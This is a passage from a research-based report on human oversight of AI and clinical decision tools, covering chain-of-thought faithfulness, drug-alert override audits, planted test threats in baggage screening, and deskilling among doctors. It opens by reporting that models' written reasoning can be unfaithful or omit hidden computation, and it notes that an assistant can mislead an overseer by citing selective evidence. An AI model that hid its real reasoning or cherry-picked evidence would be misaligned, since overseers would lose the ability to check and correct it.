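Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. Models may also do some calculation that doesn't appear in their written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that many answered more accurately when given meaningless filler text.

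Suppose an operator at a waterworks asks an assistant why the pressure is falling and adds that she suspects a faulty sensor. The assistant agrees and cites three entries from the plant's log. She can check that the entries exist, but she cannot tell from the text whether her remark decided the answer. The assistant might have agreed just as readily if she had suspected a leak. She would learn more by asking without giving her own view.

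The text can still warn her. If it says the assistant simply adopted her suggestion, she has good reason to discard the answer, but she has little reason to trust the answer more if the text doesn't say this. Young cites researchers who argue that reasoning text, though incomplete, is valuable for monitoring models. Engineers who search thousands of such texts for signs of trouble can benefit from the warnings that do appear.

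Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such text affects readers who cannot check the answer. They gave high school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation. Their reported accuracy figures imply these rates:

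| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

Seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about two, so Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them seems too harsh on it. But it did not help people reject wrong answers, which is the overseer's job. Arguments for and against the answer helped most with that, although each figure comes from fewer than 100 judgements and the advantage over showing nothing could be chance.

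### Readable models, validation and checkable evidence

One response to unreliable explanations is to use models that people can understand directly, as Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler account of it. If that account always matched the model, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. A readable model avoids this problem. For example, a hospital could predict deterioration with a scorecard that adds two points for a fast heart rate and three for low oxygen. A nurse could see that the scorecard does not account for beta blockers. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build such a model, and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque one.

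Babic and colleagues give the usual reply that opaque models are typically more accurate. Rudin is right that developers should have to demonstrate this for each task. A scorecard may do nearly as well as an opaque model with a handful of ward measurements, but readable rules are much harder to write for the pixels of an X-ray. Readability also guarantees only a faithful explanation. Patriot's written rules helped investigators find the fault afterwards but did not help the crew at the time.

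In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use, because current explanations can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Doctors want explanations largely to find out whether they can rely on a system, and testing it on many patients measures that directly. Medicine already accepts some drugs on the strength of trials, even though nobody fully understands how they work.

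The results from Chapagai and colleagues support this view, since confidence identified errors better than heat maps did. In the same study, the conventional network still ranked X-rays at Stanford well by their likelihood of showing oedema, or fluid in the lungs. But with the alarm threshold set at the original hospital, the share of oedema cases it flagged fell from 42.4 to 0.8 per cent. A hospital that validated the network only on its ranking score before buying it would not have discovered that it missed almost every case at that threshold.

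Validation gives an error rate, but the doctor has to decide about one patient. If a system is right 95 times in 100, its test results do not show which five answers are wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues could fairly answer that heat maps don't either. A flaw shared by all the test data is a harder problem for them. If portable scanners leave the same mark on images at every test hospital, and the patients scanned with them usually have pneumonia, a classifier that relies on the mark will pass every test. Engineers who examine explanations across many images may still discover the flaw. This is a good reason to keep explanations for developers, even if doctors never see them.

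An overseer might not need a faithful explanation if the display supplies evidence they can check, which is what mattered in the verification experiments. A radiologist can't describe how her brain detected a fracture, but the surgeon she shows it to doesn't need to know, because he can see it. This approach suits language models particularly well because a person can often check the reasons a model gives as claims about the patient or the plant, even though those reasons are an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer.

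The weakness of this approach is that the system chooses the evidence. The waterworks assistant could cite three genuine log entries that point to a faulty sensor and omit a fourth that points to a leak. The operator would verify all three and still reach the wrong conclusion. Asking the system for arguments on both sides reduces this risk if it finds the fourth entry.

Checkable evidence for a right answer can also hide the bad method used to reach it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares clinical language models to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well on exams, and most such patients' notes will support the diagnosis. A reviewer checking those cases one by one would not discover the shortcut until a confused patient turned out to have had a stroke.

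For an operator with twenty seconds, checkable evidence is still the best of these options, provided someone has measured the system's error rate at that site. Engineers and investigators need faithful explanations, because they have to find out why the system failed and repair it. EASA's validity objective does not specify which kind of explanation it requires, so a display should label the kind it shows. If a separate program calculated the 6.1 miles, the label could read "Separation check, not the reason for this turn".

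## Reviewing overridden and accepted recommendations: drug alerts and baggage screening

Measuring how often a system is wrong at a particular site, and how often the people there notice, requires a record of each recommendation and the response to it. The best documented records of this kind come from hospital medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and may display a warning. The doctor then either changes the order or overrides the warning.

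Most drug alerts follow written rules and use no machine learning. They also appear after the doctor has decided what to do, whereas a conflict tool may propose a clearance before the air traffic controller has thought of one. Overriding an alert takes little effort, since the doctor only has to carry on as planned, and doctors override most alerts.

### What the log contains

A typical entry in an alert log gives the alert, the patient, the clinician, the response and a reason the clinician picked from a list. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports the entries for an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times. Their main reasons were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283 times), "will review chart" (188) and "will discuss with patient" (179).

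In nearly nine in ten of these overrides, the doctor therefore promised to follow up. To find out whether the doctor did, a reviewer has to look elsewhere in the patient's record for a second blood pressure reading or a note of the conversation. If the outcome was recorded, it is usually there too.

The recorded response can also be misleading. A doctor may cancel an order when the alert appears and enter the same order again an hour later. A log of button presses would count the cancellation as an acceptance, but *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) counted any identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. The AI Act's logging rules do not expressly require most systems to record the response.

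### Judging whether an override was appropriate

In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode 88.5 per cent of drug alerts of the main types in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists separately reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, using criteria written for each type of alert, such as whether the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. They agreed in 92 per cent of cases and settled the rest by discussion or with a physician's help. They judged 81.6 per cent of the overrides appropriate.

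Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, looked for injuries from the drugs. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference suggests the pharmacists' criteria identified riskier decisions. However, nearly all the injuries were only "possible", and many were changes on a heart tracing that the patient may not have felt.

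The share of appropriate overrides varies greatly between types of alert. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers judged about 60 per cent of overrides appropriate overall, but the figures for particular types were far apart:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute from the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Substitute because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
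| Substitute because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 78.2 per cent of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Reviewers considered only 29.4 per cent of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2 per cent of sampled overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care were appropriate. The inappropriate ones put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations. This second sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent their colleagues.

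Doctors can therefore have a high override rate without being careless. In the 2022 study that counted repeated orders, only 7.3 per cent of alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who responded perfectly would override about 93 per cent of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit. The doctor may then dismiss the few alerts that matter. This is the reverse of automation bias, but in both cases the person stops telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

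### Using the reviews to repair alerts

Hospitals have mostly used override reviews to change the software, which is part of what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer of oversight. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how two large US hospital systems do this. Each night a program collects the comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts, and specialists read them on the next working day. The specialists check the patient's chart, correct the alert if necessary, and sometimes write back to the clinician.

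According to one comment, a patient had "already received beta blocker", although the alert indicated otherwise. The reviewers found that the software's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol, a common one. After they added it, the alert appeared 97 per cent less often. In another case, clinicians kept objecting that their patients did not have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alerts had not shown what triggered them, so reviewers added the relevant risk factors, vital signs and test results to the display. The alerts appeared as often as before, but anecdotal evidence suggests that clinicians found them better. Rubins and colleagues do not report whether clinicians then responded more accurately.

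*Cranky comments* (2018) used the comments clinicians wrote when overriding alerts to find malfunctions in 26 per cent of one system's active alert rules.

A programme called Clickbusters went further by recruiting clinicians to review alerts themselves. McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, report the results at Vanderbilt University's medical centre, where staff had been accepting only 1.5 per cent of alerts. Each participant chose an alert, studied who overrode it and why, contacted the people who saw it most, checked the medical evidence and proposed a change. In two three-month rounds in 2020, participants reviewed 84 alerts, modified 42 and turned off ten. These changes cut weekly alert displays by about 71,000, or 15 per cent.

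More than half of that reduction came from turning off one unnecessary alert about chronic care. Overrides are similarly concentrated at the Mayo Clinic. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) traced nearly half of them to eleven of about 1,500 alerts. One of the eleven asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications, often before the pharmacist had finished doing so. Staff overrode it 299,523 times in six months, 99 per cent of the times it appeared. Al Wahsh and colleagues learned from a panel of staff that the problem was the alert's timing rather than its content, which they could not have determined from the counts alone.

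All these programmes measured alerts, clicks or faults. Fewer interruptions should leave clinicians with more attention for the remaining alerts, but none of these results shows that patients were harmed less.

### Alerts based on machine learning

Software that learns from past prescriptions can be more selective. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long study of one such tool, MedGuard, at a hospital in Taiwan. MedGuard looks for drugs that do not fit any diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would fit. It raised an alert on 2.28 per cent of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted a suggestion in 56.55 per cent of those cases. In a systematic review that the paper cites, doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of ordinary drug alerts.

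The acceptance rate fell from 72 to 51 per cent over the year. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, or they may have become better at recognising poor suggestions. Several departments also joined partway through, and acceptance ranged from 97 per cent in ophthalmology to none in rheumatology. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for MedGuard's maker, measured how often doctors accepted a diagnosis, not whether the patient had it. If a doctor adds a plausible but wrong diagnosis at the software's suggestion, that still counts as a success in these figures.

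Reviewers did check the alerts from a different tool, MedAware, against patients' charts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that 79.7 per cent of a random sample of alerts at two Boston medical centres were clinically valid. If doctors there responded perfectly, they would override about one alert in five. A manager would need to know what share of a tool's alerts were valid to judge whether an override rate of 43 per cent was too high for that tool.

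### What reviewers cannot see

In the Boston intensive care units, a clinician overrode an alert about adding trazodone for a patient whose heart tracing was already abnormal. Trazodone can make such an abnormality worse. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, and reviewers classed the drug as a possible cause. The patient was also very ill and taking other drugs that affect the heart, so nobody can know what would have happened without trazodone.

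The same gap exists when the outcome is good. If a doctor cancels a drug after an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have prevented an injury or deprived the patient of a useful drug. Comparing patients whose doctors overrode an alert with patients whose doctors accepted it does not solve the problem, because doctors tend to override alerts when they think the patient can tolerate the drug.

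A reviewer who knows that the patient died will also find it hard to judge the override by what the clinician knew at the time. Hawley made the same complaint about criticism of the Patriot director who did not abort the interceptor. Reviewers can reduce this effect by judging the decision from a record that stops at the moment of the override, and only then reading about the outcome. But if they select cases because something went wrong, they already know roughly how each one ended.

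The reasons clinicians state are weak evidence of what they were thinking. In the feedback sample Rubins and colleagues classified, some clinicians wrote only "I understand," and another wrote "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." Busy people choose whatever reason closes the window fastest, so requiring one can produce more text without more information.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a health technology company, distinguishes five causes of an override. The clinician may have information the system lacks, disagree with its judgement, lack time, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. In one example, a nurse practitioner agrees that a patient with heart failure should start a certain drug but has never started anyone on it, so he overrides the advice and refers the patient to a cardiologist. If 35 of 50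 clinicians did this, software that learned from overrides would classify the advice as bad and stop giving it. Clinicians do not label their overrides by cause, so the cause has to be inferred from patterns, and Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of how well that works.

An alert that fails to appear leaves no entry to review, and Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that such failures are particularly hard to detect. When a software update silently disables a kidney alert, the number of overrides falls, which looks like an improvement.

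### What a saved explanation adds

Suppose a controller accepts the ten-degree turn from the earlier example, and the two aircraft pass 4.5 miles apart instead of 6.1. If the log contains only the proposal and the response, the reviewer can see only that the controller accepted a bad turn. If the log also contains the explanation, the reviewer can see that the label gave the northbound aircraft's speed as 480 knots. The radio recording shows that its pilot had already reported slowing down, so the controller had the evidence and did not use it. If the label had left out the speed, the same acceptance would point to a fault in the display.

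These two findings need different remedies, and only the first may reflect automation bias. The saved explanation also helps protect the controller from being judged in hindsight, because it records what was on the screen when they decided.

The system has to save the explanation as it appeared, because rerunning the old case on a retrained model may produce a different explanation or even a different recommendation. A saved display still does not prove that the controller read it. Recording which details they opened and how long they took to respond would help show whether they did, but would not prove it. A controller who accepts a recommendation after half a second probably did not check it carefully, but one who takes fifteen seconds may just have been talking to another aircraft.

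### The errors that operators accept

Most of the hospital programmes began with overrides. For drug alerts this makes some sense, because there are so many of them and inappropriate ones are the main danger. For an AI that is usually right, it leaves out the cases that matter most. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and operators override 60:

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Total |
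|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 910 | 30 | 940 |
| Overridden | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Operators accepted 30 of the tool's 50 errors, but a review of the 60 overrides includes none of those 30. The reviewer sees that 40 of the overrides were needless and is likely to conclude, wrongly, that operators are too suspicious of the tool and should trust it more.

The share of overrides that are correct can rise even as safety gets worse. If operators become more deferential and override only 15 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong, that share rises from one-third to two-thirds, but the number of wrong recommendations they accept also rises, from 30 to 40.

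To detect this, somebody has to review acceptances. A random tenth of the 940 acceptances is 94 cases, which would contain about three errors. Multiplying the number of errors in the sample by ten gives the right total on average, but a sample with three errors is compatible with a true total from about 7 to 80. About one sample in 25 would contain no errors.

Reviewers can find more errors by looking where errors are likely. Suppose the tool reported low confidence in 200 of the accepted recommendations, and 20 of the 30 errors are among them. Reviewing 94 of the 200 would turn up about nine errors instead of three. These nine are useful for training and repair, but reviewers cannot use them to estimate the overall error rate unless they also take a random sample of the rest. Such a search also misses errors in high-confidence recommendations, which people caught less often in the vehicle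 experiments.

With enough cases, a reviewer can compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations. The operators in the table accept 96 per cent of right recommendations and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so they can distinguish between them to some extent. Someone who accepts 95 per cent of both kinds cannot tell them apart. Singh and colleagues describe such a clinician, whose agreement looks like endorsement but gives almost no information about whether the advice was good.

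Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, audited an early version of AI Consult, a language-model tool that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit. Reviewers drew 100 visits at random, regardless of whether the clinician had followed the tool's advice. For each visit they had the notes from before the clinician used the tool, the tool's response, and the final notes, so they could see what the advice had changed.

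They rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding, 14 neutral and none harmful. One visit had too little documentation to judge. With 99 cases, the true rate of harmful responses could still plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent. The audit also found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct advice. Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically and to require clinicians to acknowledge its most serious warnings. Penda and OpenAI, the model's developer, later studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the new version made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it. That result reflects the whole redesign and the effort to get clinicians to use it, so it does not show how much the audit contributed.

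### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports have a more direct way to find out what people miss. Screeners check X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Reviewing a random sample of cleared bags would reveal little, since thousands might contain no threat. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener finds it and immediately tells them it was a test.

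A baggage screener resembles an overseer who passes hundreds of correct outputs while waiting for a wrong one, although no AI makes recommendations here. The right response to a planted image is known in advance, unlike the right response in a logged override, so reviewers do not have to reconstruct it with hindsight. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of the planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

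Supervisors also need to know how often each screener stops harmless bags, because a screener who stopped every bag would find every planted threat.

The tests may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes. A target was present in 10 per cent of ordinary trials. Students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target and told them afterwards where it was. In a later version with eye tracking, the detection rate rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, and false alarms hardly changed.

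The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In the second experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the planted target but did not inspect more items, which may explain the result. A fourth experiment indicated that the improvement came from targets seeming more common, and not from the feedback alone.

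This is a warning for anyone who plants errors in an AI's output. If every planted error in a conflict tool is a wrong speed, controllers may learn to check speeds and still overlook a missing third aircraft. The errors need to vary, and some should resemble failures that have not happened yet. However, the experiment differed from airport screening in that its participants were students looking for letters and, with the extra trials included, a target was present a quarter of the time.

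### Objections to planting errors in live work

Screeners may learn to recognise planted images by their flaws rather than by the threats they show. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After correcting for the way they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those in which it was inside a bag. They argue that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images look realistic. That is a fair reason to keep it, but the hit rate may overstate how many real weapons screeners would find, and screeners who want to avoid retraining have a reason to look for the flaws.

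Planted errors also take up operators' attention and may make them too suspicious. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 real recommendations, ten of them wrong, and 20 planted errors are added. If operators then catch 60 per cent of the real errors instead of 40, but accept 97 per cent of the right recommendations instead of 98, they catch two more real errors and make about ten more needless overrides. Leaving aside the time spent on the planted cases, adding them is worthwhile if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a needless override.

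The most serious objection to planting errors in live operations is safety. A screener who misses a fictional gun lets through a harmless bag, but a controller who accepts a planted clearance may put two aircraft on converging paths, and a planted low score on a hospital ward could delay a patient's treatment. Live planting is acceptable only if the system can always withdraw the error before anyone acts on it, and a spoken instruction to a pilot cannot be withdrawn reliably.

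When that condition isn't met, an archived case can replace a live one. Becker and colleagues suggest adding old scans with known cancers to a radiologist's work and giving feedback after each one. No current patient would depend on the answer, but the hospital would have to keep the test report out of real medical records. Controllers could use a simulator to work through recorded traffic with errors added, but they would know it was a test.

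## Whether operators learn from explanations and reviews

The hospitals that reviewed overrides mostly used the results to fix their alerts. The same records could also help train the people who respond to recommendations. These people need to learn both the task itself, such as judging how fast a heavily loaded aircraft can climb, and where the AI fails, for instance because a conflict tool receives no radio input.

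An operator can know the job without knowing the tool's weak points, or the reverse. An experienced controller who knows nothing about those weak points has to check every clearance with equal care. A trainee who has learned that the tool misses radio reports will know to check for them, but may not know how wide a turn to order instead.

Operators learning a task need the right answer and the reason for it soon after giving their own, whether or not an AI was involved. To learn where the AI fails, they need its record over many cases, sorted by circumstances and including the cases in which they accepted its advice. Suppose a tool's clearances are wrong 3 per cent of the time overall but 30 per cent of the time near thunderstorms. A controller who handles ten storm cases in a summer will meet about three errors, and may not recognise them unless someone tells her. Forty such controllers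 will meet about 120 errors in 400 storm cases, and a reviewer with all the records will almost certainly notice the pattern. Controllers who learn the pattern gain what EASA calls latent explainability.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader takes the group through what the commander intended, what happened, why it happened and how to improve, and the group ends with a plan for further training. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. They adapted the method so that one person could use it to judge an AI, in seven steps:

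1. A facilitator explains the situation and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains the AI's objectives.
3. The assessor says what they think should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the AI's next few decisions and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor says why they think it happened, and notes anything good, bad or interesting. Only then do they see the AI's explanation.
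6. The assessor says whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each set of decisions, the assessor sums up what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

Assessors commit to their own expectation and explanation before they read the AI's explanation, which should make them less likely to accept a fluent one as obvious in hindsight. In two qualitative studies by Dodge and colleagues, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts. But an Army review aims to improve the soldiers who took part in the exercise, whereas in AAR/AI a person examines the AI's decisions rather than their own.

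In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether the process helps people find faults. They recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but had never taken an AI class, and randomly assigned 33 to use AAR/AI. Everyone watched a reinforcement-learning agent lose a simplified game of StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and send them down two lanes towards each other's bases.

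At two points in the game, both groups saw the same explanation, a diagram of moves the agent had considered, the game state it predicted after each one, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten faults in the agent's reasoning. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two units called immortals, although the enemy's only building for them could produce just one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent if it bought one marine and 0.1 per cent if it bought two.

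Both groups predicted the agent's next move and then described what it had done. The AAR/AI group also had to write why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label each fault they found.

| | Without AAR/AI | With AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
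| Share of reports that matched a fault | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The groups saw the same explanation, so the difference came from how people used it. Khanna and colleagues describe the AAR/AI group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain in the table is about threefold. The researchers introduced the questions, the fixed order and the labels together, and the AAR/AI group also spent longer on the task, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these four factors.

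Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and more than four-fifths of their reports matched none of them. Yet they had up to 40 minutes for each decision and knew that the agent would lose, and the researchers had exaggerated some faults that people in pilot sessions rarely found.

Some participants seem to have learned about types of fault as well as individual faults. Those who labelled faults with concepts from the game, AI or arithmetic, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to find more faults, though better players may have been more likely to use such labels. The experiment ended with the review, so the researchers did not test whether participants could then predict when the agent would fail in a new game, or override it at the right moment. *How Far Are We?* (2023) later applied the process to students assessing ChatGPT's faults in software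 engineering, a task that also involved judging an AI without time pressure.

### Learning the task from an AI's advice

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, examined whether people pick up knowledge from advice while using it. In three online experiments, participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Each fact about nutrition, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. The first measured what the participant already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned. The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that a participant achieved:

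(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who rose from 50 to 65 per cent would score 0.3. If the score fell, the researchers divided by the first score instead.

For comparison, participants saw some facts without any AI. After answering, they found out whether they were right, either with or without a one-sentence explanation.

| Form of AI help | Gain while the help was on screen | Later gain after AI help | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain after feedback with an explanation |
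|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The AI was always right, and every form of its help improved people's answers at the time. But people who got an explanation with a recommendation learned no more than if they had only been told whether their answers were right or wrong. They learned about as much from an explanation alone as from feedback with an explanation. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same results.

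People who see a recommended meal can choose it without reading why, but people who see only "Avocados are a significant source of fat" have to find the avocado in one of the pictures and draw the conclusion themselves. This effort is probably why they remember the fact, though Gajos and Mamykina inferred this from the learning scores and did not measure attention directly. They cite a similar result from navigation, where people with a map showing their position found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them when to turn, but learned more about the area without the arrows.

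The middle row of the table suggests that deciding first is not enough to make people learn. Participants had committed to an answer, yet they learned nothing measurable from the same sentence that participants learned a good deal from when it came as feedback. One difference is that with feedback, participants found out who was right. Without it, they had only the instructions, which described the AI as right "most of the time but not always". Operators are often in the same position. A controller who accepts a turn seldom finds out whether another would have been better, but could learn this from a review.

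The participants were laypeople answering easy questions, and the researchers measured learning within minutes. The display also drew attention to the explanation when it appeared alone, but to the recommended answer when there was one. The experiments did not test what people learn from a wrong explanation. Withholding the recommendation would rarely suit a controller with twenty seconds to decide, but an instructor could do it in a simulator.

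An explanation might teach more if it addressed the mistake a person was likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional clients. For a 62-year-old who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, the simulated AI suggested pilates. A one-sided explanation listed the points in favour of pilates. A contrastive explanation described resistance training as a common choice that may build muscle better than pilates but does less for flexibility. To predict what people would choose, the researchers used a model trained on other people's unaided answers.

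Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the AI and five more alone. The AI was wrong on four of the 14.

| Help during the middle questions | Right answers afterwards, without AI | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | n/a |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Own choice first, then a contrast with it | 43% | 59% |

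The figures allow for differences in starting skill. Only the contrast with the likely choice taught people significantly more than the one-sided explanation did, and it did not reduce over-reliance, partly because of how the researchers built the task. On the questions the AI got wrong, the alternative it mentioned was wrong too, so the contrast steered people towards the better of two wrong answers. People with AI help of any kind got only 14 per cent of those questions right, about half the rate of people working alone.

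An explanation can therefore improve someone's skill without helping them catch errors at the time. Better skill might help them catch more errors later, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test this. Asking trainees how much they have learned is a poor substitute for testing them, because participants' sense of their own competence did not correlate with what they had learned.

### Whether skill fades

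Professionals already know the task, so the greater worry is that they will lose skill by working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If exposure to AI caused the fall, doctors working unaided would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per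 1,000.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI was the cause. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, or the result may reflect a longer trend. The association remained after statistical adjustment for some differences, but the centres may also have examined different kinds of patients without AI once it was available.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

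| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was running, but almost none of this gain remained after its removal, once adjusted for differences between patients. The unadjusted results seem to show some lasting gain, but patients in the phase after removal were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which are associated with finding more polyps. The lack of a clear lasting gain fits the nutrition experiments, because an AI that marks the polyp gives the doctor the answer.

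The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill either, but it does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. In both studies, doctors used AI for a short time relative to a career. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accountants' loss of skill became apparent only after their firm dropped a system it had used for years.

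Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, software that carries out many steps by itself. Supervisors approve one step after another, often too quickly to examine each one, and get less practice at the underlying work, so they become worse at judging later steps. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, they reward output that is easy to approve.

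The position paper's evidence is uneven. It draws partly on programmers' own accounts and on early research into essay writing. The colonoscopy results don't settle whether the loss of skill is lasting, even though hospitals measure that task closely. There is much stronger evidence that people stop paying attention to a reliable system.

Most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be worth trying even if skill did not fade. They include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, planted errors and audits of past decisions. A controller who practises without the conflict tool is also better prepared for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also propose having people record their own view before seeing the AI's. This did not help participants learn about nutrition, and it did not improve doctors' accuracy in the heart-sound trial, but it would show reviewers what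 an operator thought before seeing the advice, which they otherwise have to guess.

### Proposals for mutual learning in power grids, railways and air traffic

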